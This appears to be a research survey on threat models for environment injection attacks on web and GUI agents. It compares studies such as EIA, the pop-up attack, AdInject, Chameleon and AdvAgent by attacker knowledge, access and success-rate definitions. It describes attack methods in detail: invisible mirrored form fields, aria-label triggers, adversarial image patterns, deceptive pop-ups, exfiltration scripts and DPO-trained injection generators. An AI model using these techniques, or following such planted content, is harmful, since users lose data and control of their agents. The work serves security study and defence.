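# Threat Models for Environment Injection Attacks on GUI and Web Agents

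## What is an environment injection attack, and what does a threat model for one specify?

In an environment injection attack, an attacker places content in the web pages or screens that an AI agent reads, so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of its user. The targets are graphical user interface (GUI) agents and web agents, in which a language model, or a vision-language model that takes in images as well as text, reads a screen or page and then clicks, types and navigates on a person's behalf. The attacker does not alter the user's request or the agent's software. For example, a seller might upload a product photo containing a pattern too faint for shoppers to notice. A shopping agent that reaches the photo might then open the seller's listing even though another product fits its user's request better. The text, image or interface element that causes this behavior is called the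 trigger.

Published environment injection attacks assume very different attackers. In some papers the attacker owns the website, and in others they can only buy an advertisement on it. A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A success rate means little without a threat model, because the same agent can appear highly vulnerable to one attacker and nearly safe against another.

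### One step of an agent

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, the paper behind an attack called Chameleon, write a single step of such an agent as

$$a_t = M(p_s, p_u, s_t, H_t)$$

Here $M$ is the model, which outputs the next action, $a_t$. The system prompt $p_s$ contains the developer's standing instructions, such as which actions exist and how to format them. The user's request is $p_u$. The observation $s_t$ is what the agent takes in from the page at step $t$, and $H_t = [a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}]$ is the list of actions so far.

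Suppose a user asks an agent for a blue kettle under £40. By the fourth step, the agent has opened a shop, typed a search and pressed the button. The model now receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, a view of the results page and the three earlier actions. It returns some text, perhaps a sentence of reasoning followed by a command to click element 21. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents the WebMirage attack, points out that the software around the model must still turn this text into an action. The software extracts the command, looks up element 21 and clicks it. The page changes, and the loop starts again with a new observation.

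An environment injection attack changes one input to the agent, its observation. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of methods for detecting these attacks, describes the attack as replacing the clean observation with a contaminated one, so that the same model with the same prompts produces the attacker's action. The history $H_t$ is clean at first, but once the agent takes a wrong action, that action enters $H_t$. If the action was a click, it may also have led to a page the attacker fully controls.

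### Where outside content gets in

An observation can take several forms, and agents combine them differently. Some agents read the page's HTML, the source code a browser uses to draw it. The HTML includes visible text, such as a seller's product title or a forum user's comment, as well as notes and attributes that never appear on screen. Many agents instead read the accessibility tree, a structured text description of the page's elements designed for assistive technologies such as screen readers. It is shorter than the HTML but can still include text that sighted visitors do not see, such as an image's description.

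A screenshot shows roughly what a person would see, but its pixel values change before the agent's model receives them. *EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025), whose attack is also called WebInject, describes the steps: the browser turns HTML into raw pixel values, the monitor's colour profile alters those values, and the agent resizes the screenshot to suit its model. If an attacker hides a pattern in the page's pixels, it has to survive these changes.

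Many agents add Set-of-Marks, numbered labels drawn over the buttons, links and pictures in the screenshot, so that the model can point to them. The agent's software assigns the numbers, so an outsider who posts a listing normally cannot know which number it will get. Some agents also run a captioner, a separate model that turns page images into text for the main model to read. An attacker who can alter only a photograph may therefore get a sentence of their choosing into that text. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) attacked agents of this design in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, using a set of tasks they call VWA-Adv.

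A trigger may appear in only some of an agent's input channels. A form field with zero opacity is in the HTML but not in the screenshot. A faint pattern in a photograph changes the screenshot, and perhaps the caption, but not the page's own text. An attack's reach therefore depends partly on which channels the agent reads, not only on how robust its model is.

### Hostile pages and hostile users

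Typing malicious requests into an agent is a different attack from environment injection. *Agent Hacks Agents*, a 2026 study of production agents, separates the two by who the attacker is. In a direct attack, the attacker plays the user and writes the messages, and so controls $p_u$. In an indirect attack, the attacker is a content publisher who edits material the agent will encounter, while the user's harmless task stays fixed. Deng, Gui and Zhang (2026) make the same distinction in their survey, *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web*, between "prompt abuse" and environment injection.

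Whether an instruction is an injection depends on the user's task, so the wording of a trigger is not always enough to tell. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a line asking the reader to send the finished report to a certain address. An agent that sends the report has followed an injected instruction if the user wanted a summary, but a legitimate one if the user told it to carry out the document's instructions.

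Environment injection attacks developed from indirect prompt injection and adversarial images. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake and colleagues (2023) described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will later retrieve, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. In *EIA*, Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) describe their Environmental Injection Attack as a form of indirect prompt injection adapted to the page where the agent acts. Some later authors use "EIA" for the whole class of attacks. Work on adversarial images from 2013 onwards showed that small changes to a picture can make an image classifier give a wrong answer, and later researchers extended the method to models that produce text. These altered images may contain no instructions, so "prompt injection" is a slightly awkward name for them. Wu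 and colleagues note that attackers have less control when the target is an agent. Earlier attackers could usually alter nearly all of the model's input, while a seller on a shopping site controls one picture that covers about 5% of the screenshot's pixels.

### Five dimensions of attacker power

Papers report the attacker's knowledge of the model most consistently. A white-box attacker has the parameters of a model in the agent and can compute gradients through it to find small changes to an image that make a chosen output more likely. An agent can contain several models, so an attacker may have the captioner's weights but know nothing about the main model. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters but may have query access, which is the ability to run the target agent, or a copy of it, and learn from the outcome. An attacker without query access can still optimise a trigger on a surrogate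 model, an open model that stands in for the target, and hope for transfer, meaning that the trigger also works on the target.

Write access is the part of the page or screen that the attacker can change. Anyone who controls the page's source can change all of it. This includes the owner, an intruder, a dishonest developer, and the author of a contaminated library that honest developers have built into their site. Liao and colleagues base their threat model on the last two. An ordinary user can change only their own listing or post, and an advertiser can fill a slot with text, images and links. Attacks through images usually also have a perturbation bound, the largest change allowed to any pixel value, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. The bound is 16/256 for the VWA-Adv attacker and 32/255, about twice as large, for the Chameleon attacker. Some experiments give the attacker access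 that outsiders do not have. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, inserted their fake pop-ups directly into the agent's observation, whereas a real attacker would have to get them onto the page.

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows about the user's request, which may be its exact wording, only its general kind, or nothing. In the pop-up study, the default attacker knows the full request and tailors the pop-up to it. In WebInject, the attacker guesses a set of likely requests from the page's content. Liao and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the task nor the agent's earlier actions.

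Attackers also differ in their control over the trigger's position and surroundings, which site owners have and sellers do not. Zhang, Li and colleagues show two searches for "Apple" on the Chinese shopping site JD.com, made in separate sessions, in which the same product image appears in different places with different neighbours. Han and colleagues note that when the layout shifts, the labels shift too, so a trigger that reliably makes the model answer "click 3" may send the browser to a rival's product.

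Exposure is whether the agent encounters the trigger during its task. It differs from position, since a trigger can occupy the best spot on a page that the agent never opens. Wu and colleagues started each run on the page containing the trigger, reasoning that a success rate makes no sense if the agent never sees the attack. This is a sound way to measure a model's robustness, but it doesn't show how often an agent in ordinary use would encounter the trigger.

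"Black-box" describes only the first of these dimensions, knowledge of the model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) treats model access and knowledge of the user's task as independent, and its black-box attacker can query the model through its public interface. In *AutoPI* (2026), a study of automated attacks on agents, the black-box attacker also receives the user's current task and many attempts, a setting the paper calls deliberately permissive. *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which delivers attacks through advertisements, uses the same term for the weakest attacker of the three, who cannot interact with the agent at all and has no specific knowledge of its task.

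The label "black-box" can mislead even careful readers. Liu and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who knows neither the model nor the user's prompt, but they classify the pop-up attack as black-box even though its default version depends on the user's request.

### What an attack success rate counts

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their stated goal. Evaluators can differ on which runs they count as attacked and on what they count as achieving the goal.

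Suppose a researcher runs the kettle request 100 times in a shop where one listing contains a trigger. In 80 runs, the agent opens a results page that shows the listing, and so reads the trigger. It clicks the listing in 40 runs and buys the attacker's kettle in 20. The ASR is 80%, 40% or 20%, depending on whether reading, clicking or buying counts as success.

The denominator moves the figures again. Leave out the 20 runs in which the agent never met the trigger, and the click rate rises from 40% to 50% and the purchase rate from 20% to 25%. Or count steps instead of runs. If the listing stayed on screen for four steps in each exposed run, the agent had 320 chances to click it and took 40 of them, which is 12.5%. For the attacker's income, the figure that matters is a product:

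$$P(\text{purchase}) = P(\text{exposure}) \times P(\text{click} \mid \text{exposure}) \times P(\text{purchase} \mid \text{click})$$

With these numbers, that is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. Even this may overstate the attack's effect, since the agent might have bought that kettle in a few of the runs without the attack.

Published definitions differ in just these ways. Three benchmarks supply most of the tasks:

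- Mind2Web is a dataset of 2,350 human-written tasks on 137 real websites.
- VisualWebArena is a working test environment with a classifieds site, a forum and a shop, built for agents that need to see images.
- OSWorld tests agents on a real desktop operating system, including its browser.

The pop-up study by Zhang and colleagues and AdInject both use VisualWebArena and OSWorld, but their rates are not comparable. The pop-up study divides the number of clicks on the pop-up by the number of steps at which a pop-up was present. AdInject divides the number of tasks in which the agent clicked the advertisement by the total number of tasks. Its advertisement closes after the click because the paper regards the click as the critical step in the attack, and it acknowledges that it did not test what an attacker could do next.

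VWA-Adv uses a stricter test of outcomes. Its scripts check at the end of the run whether the attacker's goal was met, such as having a particular item in the basket. Wu and colleagues kept only tasks that a good agent could complete without interference. Liao and colleagues score 177 single action steps from Mind2Web, all involving personal data. Chameleon uses simulated pages from six websites and counts an attack as successful only if the model's answer exactly matches the target command.

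Han and colleagues report two attack success rates (ASRs). The step-level ASR requires the browser to carry out the click on the attacker's element. The multi-step ASR also requires the agent to finish the resulting purchase or booking. They include only tasks in which the agent, without the attack, succeeded and chose a different element at that step, so the rates exclude choices the agent would have made anyway.

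### Seven attacks on the five dimensions

The table lists what each attacker has in the main version of the attack. The last column shows how the agent encountered the trigger in the tests.

| Attack | Knowledge of the model | Write access | User intent knowledge | Position and surroundings | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-ups, Zhang and colleagues | Black-box, but knows the agent framework; query access not specified | A clickable image on the screen and its text description | Exact request | Knows the exact position; uses free screen space | Present at every step with room for it |
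| EIA, Liao and colleagues | Black-box; query access not specified | Whole HTML, including scripts | None; works from what the site offers | Chooses the place in the page | Tests use steps that involve personal data |
| VWA-Adv, Wu and colleagues | White-box for the captioner; other versions use surrogates or plain text | One image or one text in the attacker's own listing | Not specified; each test starts from one known task | Controls only their own content | Run starts where the trigger is |
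| WebInject, Wang and colleagues | White-box for the agent's model | Page source, and through it the page's pixels | A guessed set of likely requests | Controls the page, but not the user's monitor | Assumes that the agent visits the page |
| Chameleon, Zhang and colleagues | White-box for the agent's model; separate transfer tests | One uploaded image | None | No control; knows the site's general layout | Trigger in every test screenshot |
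| WebMirage, Han and colleagues | White-box for model and agent code during preparation | One image | Typical goals on the site | No control; knows the site's general layout | Image present at the step under test |
| AdInject, Wang and colleagues | Black-box, no query access | One static advertisement | None; an optional version guesses from the homepage | Limited to standard advertising formats | Testers insert one advertisement per task |

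No row is weak or strong in every column. EIA needs the whole HTML but not the request, while Chameleon and WebMirage need only a single image but also the weights. The exposure column differs from the others because the experimenters always helped the attack. None of the seven main evaluations estimates how often an agent on an ordinary errand would encounter the trigger, so the first factor in the product above is in effect set to one.

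### The AdInject critique

In 2025, AdInject argued that earlier work gave the attacker too much knowledge and access. It called three assumptions "unrealistic to satisfy in practice": knowing the user's intent, editing the page's HTML, and having model parameters. As examples, it cited the pop-up attacker, who knows the request and can put content anywhere on the screen, the EIA attacker, who rewrites the site's HTML, and the VWA-Adv attacker, who has the parameters of the agent's model or its captioner. It also argued that these attacks lack generality, because a trigger made for one request or agent will often encounter a different request or agent.

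This critique is mostly fair as a description of the default settings, but less fair to the papers as a whole. Zhang, Yu and Yang also tested pop-ups written from a guess at the user's request or without regard to it, and Wu and colleagues included attacks that don't need the target's parameters. The critique also combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the assumptions rarely hold. Those who disagree can reply that contaminated libraries do reach honest websites, and that many agents run on open models whose weights anyone can download. The second is that the attacks depend on the assumptions, which can be tested by removing one and measuring the ASR again.

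AdInject is open to the same questions. It delivered its advertisements through a mock server that wrote them into the test browser, and it acknowledges that a real platform's moderation might have blocked them. Liao and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Chameleon also call their threat models realistic, but each grants the attacker different powers.

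## How much depends on the attacker knowing what the user asked for?

The exact wording of a user's request is the hardest part for an attacker to learn, because the user gives it to the agent and not to the web page. The kind of task people usually bring to a site is much easier to learn. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that tamper with an agent's decisions, the attacker is a legitimate participant, such as a vendor or a buyer, who can foresee which decisions their content will inform but never sees the task. An attacker who knows nothing about the request needs a trigger that could interrupt any task. The pop-ups in *ANGLER* (2026), another benchmark for web agents, typically pose as a required verification or security check.

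### The pop-up attack

The pop-up study by Zhang and colleagues tested the exact request, a guess and a generic alarm on the same agents, so the three can be compared directly. Each pop-up has up to four parts. The attention hook, a phrase of a few words, appears at the top. By default, GPT-4o writes it by summarising the user's request, so that the pop-up looks like part of the task. An instruction to click a position or numbered label appears below the hook, followed by a banner reading "OK", which makes the pop-up look like a button. If the agent reads the accessibility tree, the attacker also adds an ALT descriptor, a text description of the image that repeats the hook and the instruction.

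The tests used 50 easy OSWorld tasks, with a limit of 15 steps, and 72 easy VisualWebArena tasks, with a limit of 30. On OSWorld, one type of agent received only the screenshot, while the other received a Set-of-Marks screenshot and the accessibility tree. The VisualWebArena tests used only the second type. At every step where the screen had a large enough empty rectangle, the researchers' software added a pop-up that did nothing when clicked.

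The agents clicked the pop-up at 86% of the steps where one was present, averaged over five models. On OSWorld, the rate was 80–100% for screenshot agents and 89–95% for Set-of-Marks agents. On VisualWebArena, it was 62–78%. Even harmless clicks used up the agents' steps. The Set-of-Marks agent running GPT-4 Turbo completed 52% of its OSWorld tasks without pop-ups and 8% with them. All five models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) date from 2024, so these rates are historical. However, *LaSM* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending against pop-ups, still describes GUI agents as highly vulnerable to them.

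Zhang and colleagues then changed the hook and tested GPT-4 Turbo on OSWorld and GPT-4o on VisualWebArena. The table shows how often the agent clicked the pop-up, as a share of the steps where one appeared. The last row comes from a separate test in which the pop-up had no text.

| Hook | OSWorld, screenshot only | OSWorld, Set-of-Marks | VisualWebArena, Set-of-Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the real request | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
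| Guess from the current screen | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |
| Fake virus alert | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
| Blank pop-up | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

Replacing the real request with a guess cut the average from 82.4% to 32.1%, a relative fall of 61%. The paper's introduction gives that 61% as the effect of replacing the request with anything else, but it applies only to the guesses. The virus alert averaged 49.8%, a relative fall of about 40%, and worked almost as well as the real request against the screenshot agent.

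Zhang and colleagues suggest that screenshot agents try to deal with the alert before returning to the task. Set-of-Marks agents also read the alert as text, and the researchers suspect that safety training on text made these agents more wary. That may be part of the explanation, but it can't account for why one Set-of-Marks agent clicked the alert at 58.3% of steps and the other at 1.1%. The two agents ran different models in different environments, and the study did not separate the effects of model and environment.

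Even the attacker who guesses the user's intent has information that a seller or an advertiser would not normally have. GPT-4o received the accessibility tree of the agent's current screen and had to guess the intent in fewer than five words. But it guessed from a single prompt, without the user's profile or browsing history, and Zhang and colleagues expect that a real attacker could do better.

The study never removes the hook alone, which would be a cleaner test of the request's value. The blank pop-up lacks the instruction and the "OK" banner as well as the hook, so its near-zero rates show only that an empty box attracts few clicks. Emptying the ALT descriptor removes the request from the text channel but leaves it in the picture. The click rate for Set-of-Marks agents then fell from 91.8% to 68.1% on OSWorld and from 62.1% to 42.9% on VisualWebArena, but this change also removes the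 written instruction.

When the pop-up's instruction to click didn't give a location, the screenshot agent's rate fell to 11.3%, while the Set-of-Marks agents stayed at 72.8% and 58.4% because the pop-up already had a numbered label. Halving the pop-up's size made little difference, and changing "OK" to an advertisement notice left every rate above 55%. A system prompt telling agents to ignore pop-ups barely helped. A more specific prompt, which also told them to ignore clicking instructions, lowered the rates on OSWorld to 52.0% and 72.3% but had almost no effect on VisualWebArena.

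Even knowing the user's exact request does not always help the attacker. Zhang and colleagues found that the attack often failed when the user wanted information already on the page. The hook repeated the question but could not supply the answer, and the agent tended to return the answer it could see.

### Does AdInject describe the pop-up study correctly?

In the AdInject paper, Wang and colleagues criticise the pop-up attack for depending on the user's request. This is true of the default version and the versions that guess the request, but not of the virus alert shown to screenshot agents, which lost only 3.3 percentage points. However, when Wang and colleagues re-ran the virus alert and a guessed request as advertisements, both drew far fewer clicks than the AdInject design.

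The pop-up study's software inserted pop-ups into the agent's observation instead of the page. For Set-of-Marks agents, it also wrote an entry for the pop-up into the accessibility tree, with a label number, a role and the ALT descriptor. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far when they also claim that agents using certain inputs, such as the accessibility tree, cannot read the pop-ups because they are not in the page. By default, the entry presented the pop-up as clickable. A non-clickable entry lowered the click rate only slightly, from 91.8% to 89.0% on OSWorld and from 62.1% to 59.5% on VisualWebArena.

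The difference matters most for an agent that reads only the accessibility tree, because it never sees a pop-up drawn on the screenshot. To reach that agent, the attacker needs an entry in the tree, which on a real site the browser builds from the page. Researchers who write the entry themselves assume that the browser would produce a suitable one. Zhang and colleagues did not test a tree-only agent, so their results don't show how well the attack would work on one.

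Wang and colleagues placed their advertisement in the page as a real element, so the browser processed it like any other page content. On VisualWebArena, tree-only agents clicked the advertisement in 73% of tasks with GPT-4o, 38% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the agents also received a screenshot, the rates rose to 94%, 67% and 67%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The results show that tree-only agents can be attacked through the page, but they are weak evidence about the pop-up study's design, because the wording was different and the advertisement did not depend on the user's request.

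Because the study altered the agent's observation, clicking its pop-ups did nothing. An agent could click, see no change and try again, and each attempt counted toward the step-level ASR. Zhang and colleagues observed agents stuck in this loop. Wang and colleagues also saw agents repeat the click, which is another reason their advertisement closes after one click.

Later work has dealt with the two criticisms separately. *Prismata* (2026), which proposes a defence for web agents, tests pop-ups only in parts of the page that an outsider could realistically change. The pop-ups' content is still related to the user's task, so the tests address where an attacker could place a pop-up but not how the attacker would know the task.

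### Distractions that do not match the request

*Caution for the Environment* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents can be distracted when nobody is attacking them. Its 1,198 simulated screenshots contain ordinary distractions such as a pop-up offer, a fake search result, an unrelated product or a chat message suggesting a different action. An agent saw one screenshot and predicted one action, which the researchers scored as faithful to the user's goal, distracted or invalid.

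With a plain prompt, GPT-4o chose the distraction 9% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14% and GLM-4v 28%, averaged over the four kinds of screen. SeeClick, a model trained for GUI work, followed distractions in only 7% of cases, but 47% of its actions were invalid, so its low rate is not evidence of good judgement. Giving the agents a list of available actions often made the results worse. On the pop-up screens, it raised GPT-4o's rate from 7% to 26%. All these models are from 2024 or earlier. A later benchmark, *AgentHijack*, tests newer computer-use agents under nine kinds of non-malicious disruption, including pop-ups and changes of screen resolution.

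A distraction in this dataset suggests something other than what the user wants, but it may still be close to the request. The paper's algorithm generates distractions from the page alone, yet the example prompt in its appendix gives GPT-4 the user's goal and asks for temptations "highly related" to it. In one example, the user wants tomorrow's weather in Berlin, and the distraction suggests looking up Shanghai instead. The results therefore show that a distraction can work without matching the request, but they may overstate how well a wholly unrelated one would work.

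Ma and colleagues also tested a real attacker who eavesdrops on the user's messages and alters the page on its way to the agent. The attacker rewrites the two buttons in a pop-up. The accept button gets ambiguous wording that seems to serve both the user's goal and the attacker's, while the reject button gets emotionally loaded wording that discourages refusal. GPT-4o followed the ordinary pop-up 5% of the time. It followed the rewritten one 39% of the time with the new accept button, 33% with the new reject button and 40% with both.

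Some of the rise seems to come from persuasive wording that an attacker who doesn't know the request could also use. In the test, the attacker writes the reject button from the distraction, without consulting the user's goal again, and this change accounts for most of the effect. The test covered only eight goals, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

### From matching users to all users

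A trigger on a public page meets many users, and only some of them will have the request the attacker had in mind. Let $m$ be the share of users whose task matches, $s_1$ the success rate among them, and $s_0$ the success rate among everyone else. The success rate across all users is then

$$S = m s_1 + (1-m)s_0$$

Take some invented values. Suppose 2% of users match, the attack succeeds on 80% of them, and it succeeds on 3% of the others:

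$$S = 0.02 \times 0.80 + 0.98 \times 0.03 = 0.0454$$

An attack that succeeds 80% of the time when tested on matching tasks would succeed against about 4.5% of these users. Nearly two thirds of those successes would come from users whose request did not match, because there are so many of them.

The same calculation shows when a generic trigger works better. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an alarm succeeds on 20% of users whatever they asked for. With $s_1$ and $s_0$ as before, the tailored trigger does better only if more than about 22% of users match. An attacker can raise $m$ by aiming at a broader group ("wants a kettle" instead of "wants a blue kettle under £40"), though the looser fit may lower $s_1$. Testing can show how loose the fit can be. The WebMirage study, for example, tried its attack on reworded requests.

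Published rates cannot always be used directly in the formula. *Beyond Instruction Override* pairs each attack with a task that reaches the relevant decision, because an attacker who does not know the task cannot guarantee this. Its results therefore correspond to $s_1$, not $S$. The guesses in the pop-up study presumably include both right and wrong ones, but the paper does not report how many of each. If a correct guess worked as well as a summary of the real request, at most about 13% of the VisualWebArena guesses could have been correct (8.0 / 62.1 ≈ 0.13).

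That study also counts steps, whereas $S$ counts users. In one OSWorld test with a defensive prompt, the agent clicked at 10.4% of steps but at least once in 44% of tasks. The chance of catching a given user can therefore be much higher than the rate per step.

### When the page gives the request away

On a page that only sells train tickets, nearly every visitor wants to buy one. If $m$ is 0.90 and the other invented values stay the same, $S$ rises from 4.5% to about 72%. The attacker still doesn't know the destination or the date, but may not need to. The site's owner can read both once the agent fills in the form, but an advertiser on the same page usually cannot. Requests on email and messaging sites are also predictable, though less so. *VPI-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks that agents read from the screen, pairs its email site with requests about emails and its messaging site with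 requests about messages.

An attacker who guesses the user's request from the page can be wrong even when the page has an obvious purpose. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the user wants the status of tomorrow's flights from New York to Columbus, Ohio. The agent is on the Delta Air Lines homepage with the booking form open, so an attacker would naturally guess that the user wants to book a flight.

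An attacker can infer far less about the request from the homepage of a large shop or forum, since visitors come for thousands of different things. Pages deeper in the site narrow the possibilities, and a seller can assume that most agents opening a kettle listing are looking for a kettle. On a desktop, the attacker may have to watch the agent at work. The pop-up attack in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) does this by passing the three most recent screenshots to a vision-language model, which identifies the open application and what has just changed. A second model then writes a pop-up to match. This attacker doesn't need to know the request but does need to see the user's screen, which a seller with one listing cannot do.

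## Who can edit a page's HTML, and what does that power allow?

A website's owner doesn't need to see the user's screen, because the owner controls what the agent finds on the page. Other people can gain the same power without owning the site. Liao and colleagues consider dishonest developers and compromised code libraries. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe the developer of a phishing site, which collects personal data by deception, and an intruder who breaks into a legitimate site and alters its interface.

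| Attacker | What they can change | How agents reach the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of a malicious site | Every page on the site and the server behind it | The attacker has to attract them |
| Dishonest developer at an honest company | The pages they work on, if colleagues miss the change | Through the site's normal traffic |
| Author of a contaminated library | Any page that loads the library, possibly on many sites | Through the normal traffic of all those sites |
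| Intruder who exploits a flaw in a site | Anything from one page to the whole site, depending on the flaw | Through the site's normal traffic, until the owner repairs it |

These powers exist mainly on the web. *MobileProbe* (2026), a study of phone agents, notes that Android isolates apps from one another, which makes invisible HTML injection largely infeasible for outsiders without special privileges.

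### Owning a page and altering a trusted one

The ability to edit a page's HTML is much more useful to an attacker on a trusted site than on a page the attacker publishes. An attacker has complete control of their own page, but it starts with no visitors. Altering an airline's booking page gives the attacker access to the airline's customers, whose agents arrive ready to enter names and card numbers.

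*WIPI* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested an attacker who publishes their own page. When the user asks the agent to open the page, the agent retrieves its text, including instructions that redirect it. The attacker hides these instructions from people by making the text tiny, transparent or off-screen. The attacker doesn't know the model's parameters or system prompt, but can use the same agents as any other customer. In results from early 2024, ChatGPT with seven web plugins, eight custom GPTs and three open-source agents carried out the planted instructions more than 90% of the time on average. Liao and colleagues note that the study mainly concerned models that retrieve pages, not agents that act on them, and that it assumed the attacker knew the user wanted a summary.

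Even full control of the page did not guarantee that the model would read the trigger. In a preliminary test with one plugin and a real blog post, ChatGPT could usually repeat the planted text when it was at the top of the page, but never when it was in the middle or at the end, because the plugin truncated long pages.

A site's owner may be able to attack an agent without planting instructions. In *GapLeak* (2026), the attacker controls only a legitimate web form, and the agent keeps to its user's task throughout. The paper warns that defences which look for suspicious instructions may therefore miss the attack. The defence in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) trusts website operators and treats only content from third parties, such as reviewers, sellers and advertisers, as hostile. That may be reasonable for a shop with a good reputation, but it offers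 no assurance if someone has compromised the shop.

### How EIA works

In Liao and colleagues' Environmental Injection Attack, the attacker alters a page on a site the user trusts. The attacker wants to steal either one piece of personal data, such as an email address, or the user's entire request. Because the attacker doesn't know the request, they base the attack on the fields the site offers. The attack must also let the agent finish its task, since a user who noticed a failure might stop using the site.

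The target is SeeAct, an agent that chooses each action in two stages. In the first, called action generation, the model looks at a screenshot and describes the next action in words. In the second, called action grounding, it receives that description along with the screenshot and the HTML, and picks the element to use. Liao and colleagues write the altered page as

$$h^* = E(h, \mathrm{PI}, \alpha, \beta)$$

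Here $h$ is the original HTML and $E$ is the injection method. PI stands for "persuasive instruction", a short text that presents a false field as the right place for the user's data. The opacity $\alpha$ ranges from 0 (invisible) to 1, and $\beta$ is the position of the false field.

An attacker who can edit a page's HTML can inject instructions in two ways. Form injection adds a new form and puts the instruction either in its text or in its aria-label, an attribute that describes an element to screen readers. Mirror injection copies the genuine field, including its style and naming, and adds the instruction to an attribute of the copy. The researchers tried eight positions from the top of the page to the bottom, most of them close to the genuine field. By default, they made the injected field invisible by setting its opacity to zero, but it still takes up space and can leave an odd white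 gap.

To collect the data, a script monitors the fake field and sends its contents to an outside site once the agent has stopped typing for one second. The script then removes the field, and the agent continues with its task.

Liao and colleagues tested the attack on 177 action steps from Mind2Web, using saved copies of real pages. An attack succeeded if the agent chose the false field and typed a value that almost exactly matched the correct value. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over the eight positions, the highest ASR for any combination of method and position, and the share of steps that each model got right without an attack.

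| Model | Form injection, text | Form injection, aria-label | Mirror injection | Highest ASR | Correct without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 45% | 44% | 38% | 70% | 78% |
| Llava-1.6-Qwen-72B | 35% | 22% | 18% | 49% | 55% |
| Llava-1.6-Mistral-7B | 11% | 6% | 5% | 16% | 10% |

The 70% comes from mirror injection just above the genuine field, the best of 24 combinations for GPT-4V. The average over all 24 is about 42%, and mirror injection at the bottom of the page succeeded 4% of the time. Liao and colleagues think a false field above the genuine one works well partly because the agent encounters it first. They also conclude more capable models are more vulnerable. But the scoring exaggerates the difference between models, because an attack counts as successful only if the model types the right value, and the smallest model could rarely do that even on a clean page.

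Stealing the full request was much harder. With an invisible field, the ASR was zero for all three models. The screenshot used for action generation looked normal, so the output of that stage was to type, for example, the recipient's name. The altered HTML could still lead the second stage to the false field, but the agent typed the name there instead of the request. Liao and colleagues then raised the opacity to 0.2, which made the instruction faintly visible in the screenshot. GPT-4V's ASR rose to as much as 16%, while the two Llava models stayed at zero.

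The GPT-4V agent usually continued normally at the step after the theft, and system-prompt warnings about prompt injection made almost no difference. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, flagged none of the altered pages. Liao and colleagues say this is because the attack uses ordinary language instead of malicious code, although the complete attack also needs a script that sends data to an outsider.

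All three models date from 2023 or 2024, so these rates are outdated. The 2025 studies described below tested newer models but used different attacks.

### Is EIA's access realistic?

Wang and colleagues object that attackers rarely have HTML access. Liao and colleagues can point to dishonest developers and contaminated libraries as ways to get it. Their only evidence for the libraries is the backdoor in XZ, a widely used Linux library. The backdoor shows that attackers can get malicious code into such software, but XZ does not build web pages, so the case doesn't show how often this happens to libraries that do.

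The paper tends to combine the strengths of the two kinds of attacker. Someone who contaminates a library may reach many sites but cannot easily adjust the false field to each page by hand. A dishonest developer can make those adjustments, but only on the sites they work on. In the main experiment, a script inserted the fields automatically, sometimes leaving visible gaps. The paper also shows five pages where the injection is almost impossible to see, though one needed manual adjustment. SeeAct leaked the data on four of the five. Five pages are too few to establish how well a library attacker could hide the changes across the web.

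A stronger objection is that the attacker gains little. Someone who can run scripts on a booking page can already copy whatever the agent types into the genuine fields, and the site's owner receives that data anyway. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary web attacks can steal specific personal data under the same threat model. The 70% figure still shows that GPT-4V was easy to mislead.

The full request is different, because the user gives it to the agent, which does not normally type it into the page. The 16% figure is therefore the better measure of what EIA adds. Agents make HTML access more dangerous mainly when it lets the attacker reach something outside the page, such as information the agent holds or an action it can take on another site.

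### AdvAgent

*AdvAgent* (Xu, Kang et al., 2024) gives the attacker the same access as EIA does, for the same two reasons. The attack, earlier called AdvWeb, changes what the agent types. In one example, the user asks for Microsoft shares and the agent enters NVIDIA. The paper calls the attack black-box because the attacker has no access to the model's parameters, its output probabilities or the agent's software. But the attacker can write to hidden parts of the HTML and query the agent while preparing the attack.

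The trigger is text in an attribute that the browser does not draw, usually the aria-label. A separate language model, which the paper calls the prompter, learns to write this text in three steps:

1. GPT-4 writes ten candidate texts for each training task, and the researchers try them on the target agent and record which ones succeed.
2. The prompter, which starts as the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct, learns to imitate the successful texts.
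3. The prompter then trains on successes and failures together, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes preferred outputs more likely than rejected ones.

For a page $h$, a successful text $q^+$ and a failed text $q^-$, the last step minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(q^+ \mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(q^+ \mid h)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(q^- \mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(q^- \mid h)}\right)$$

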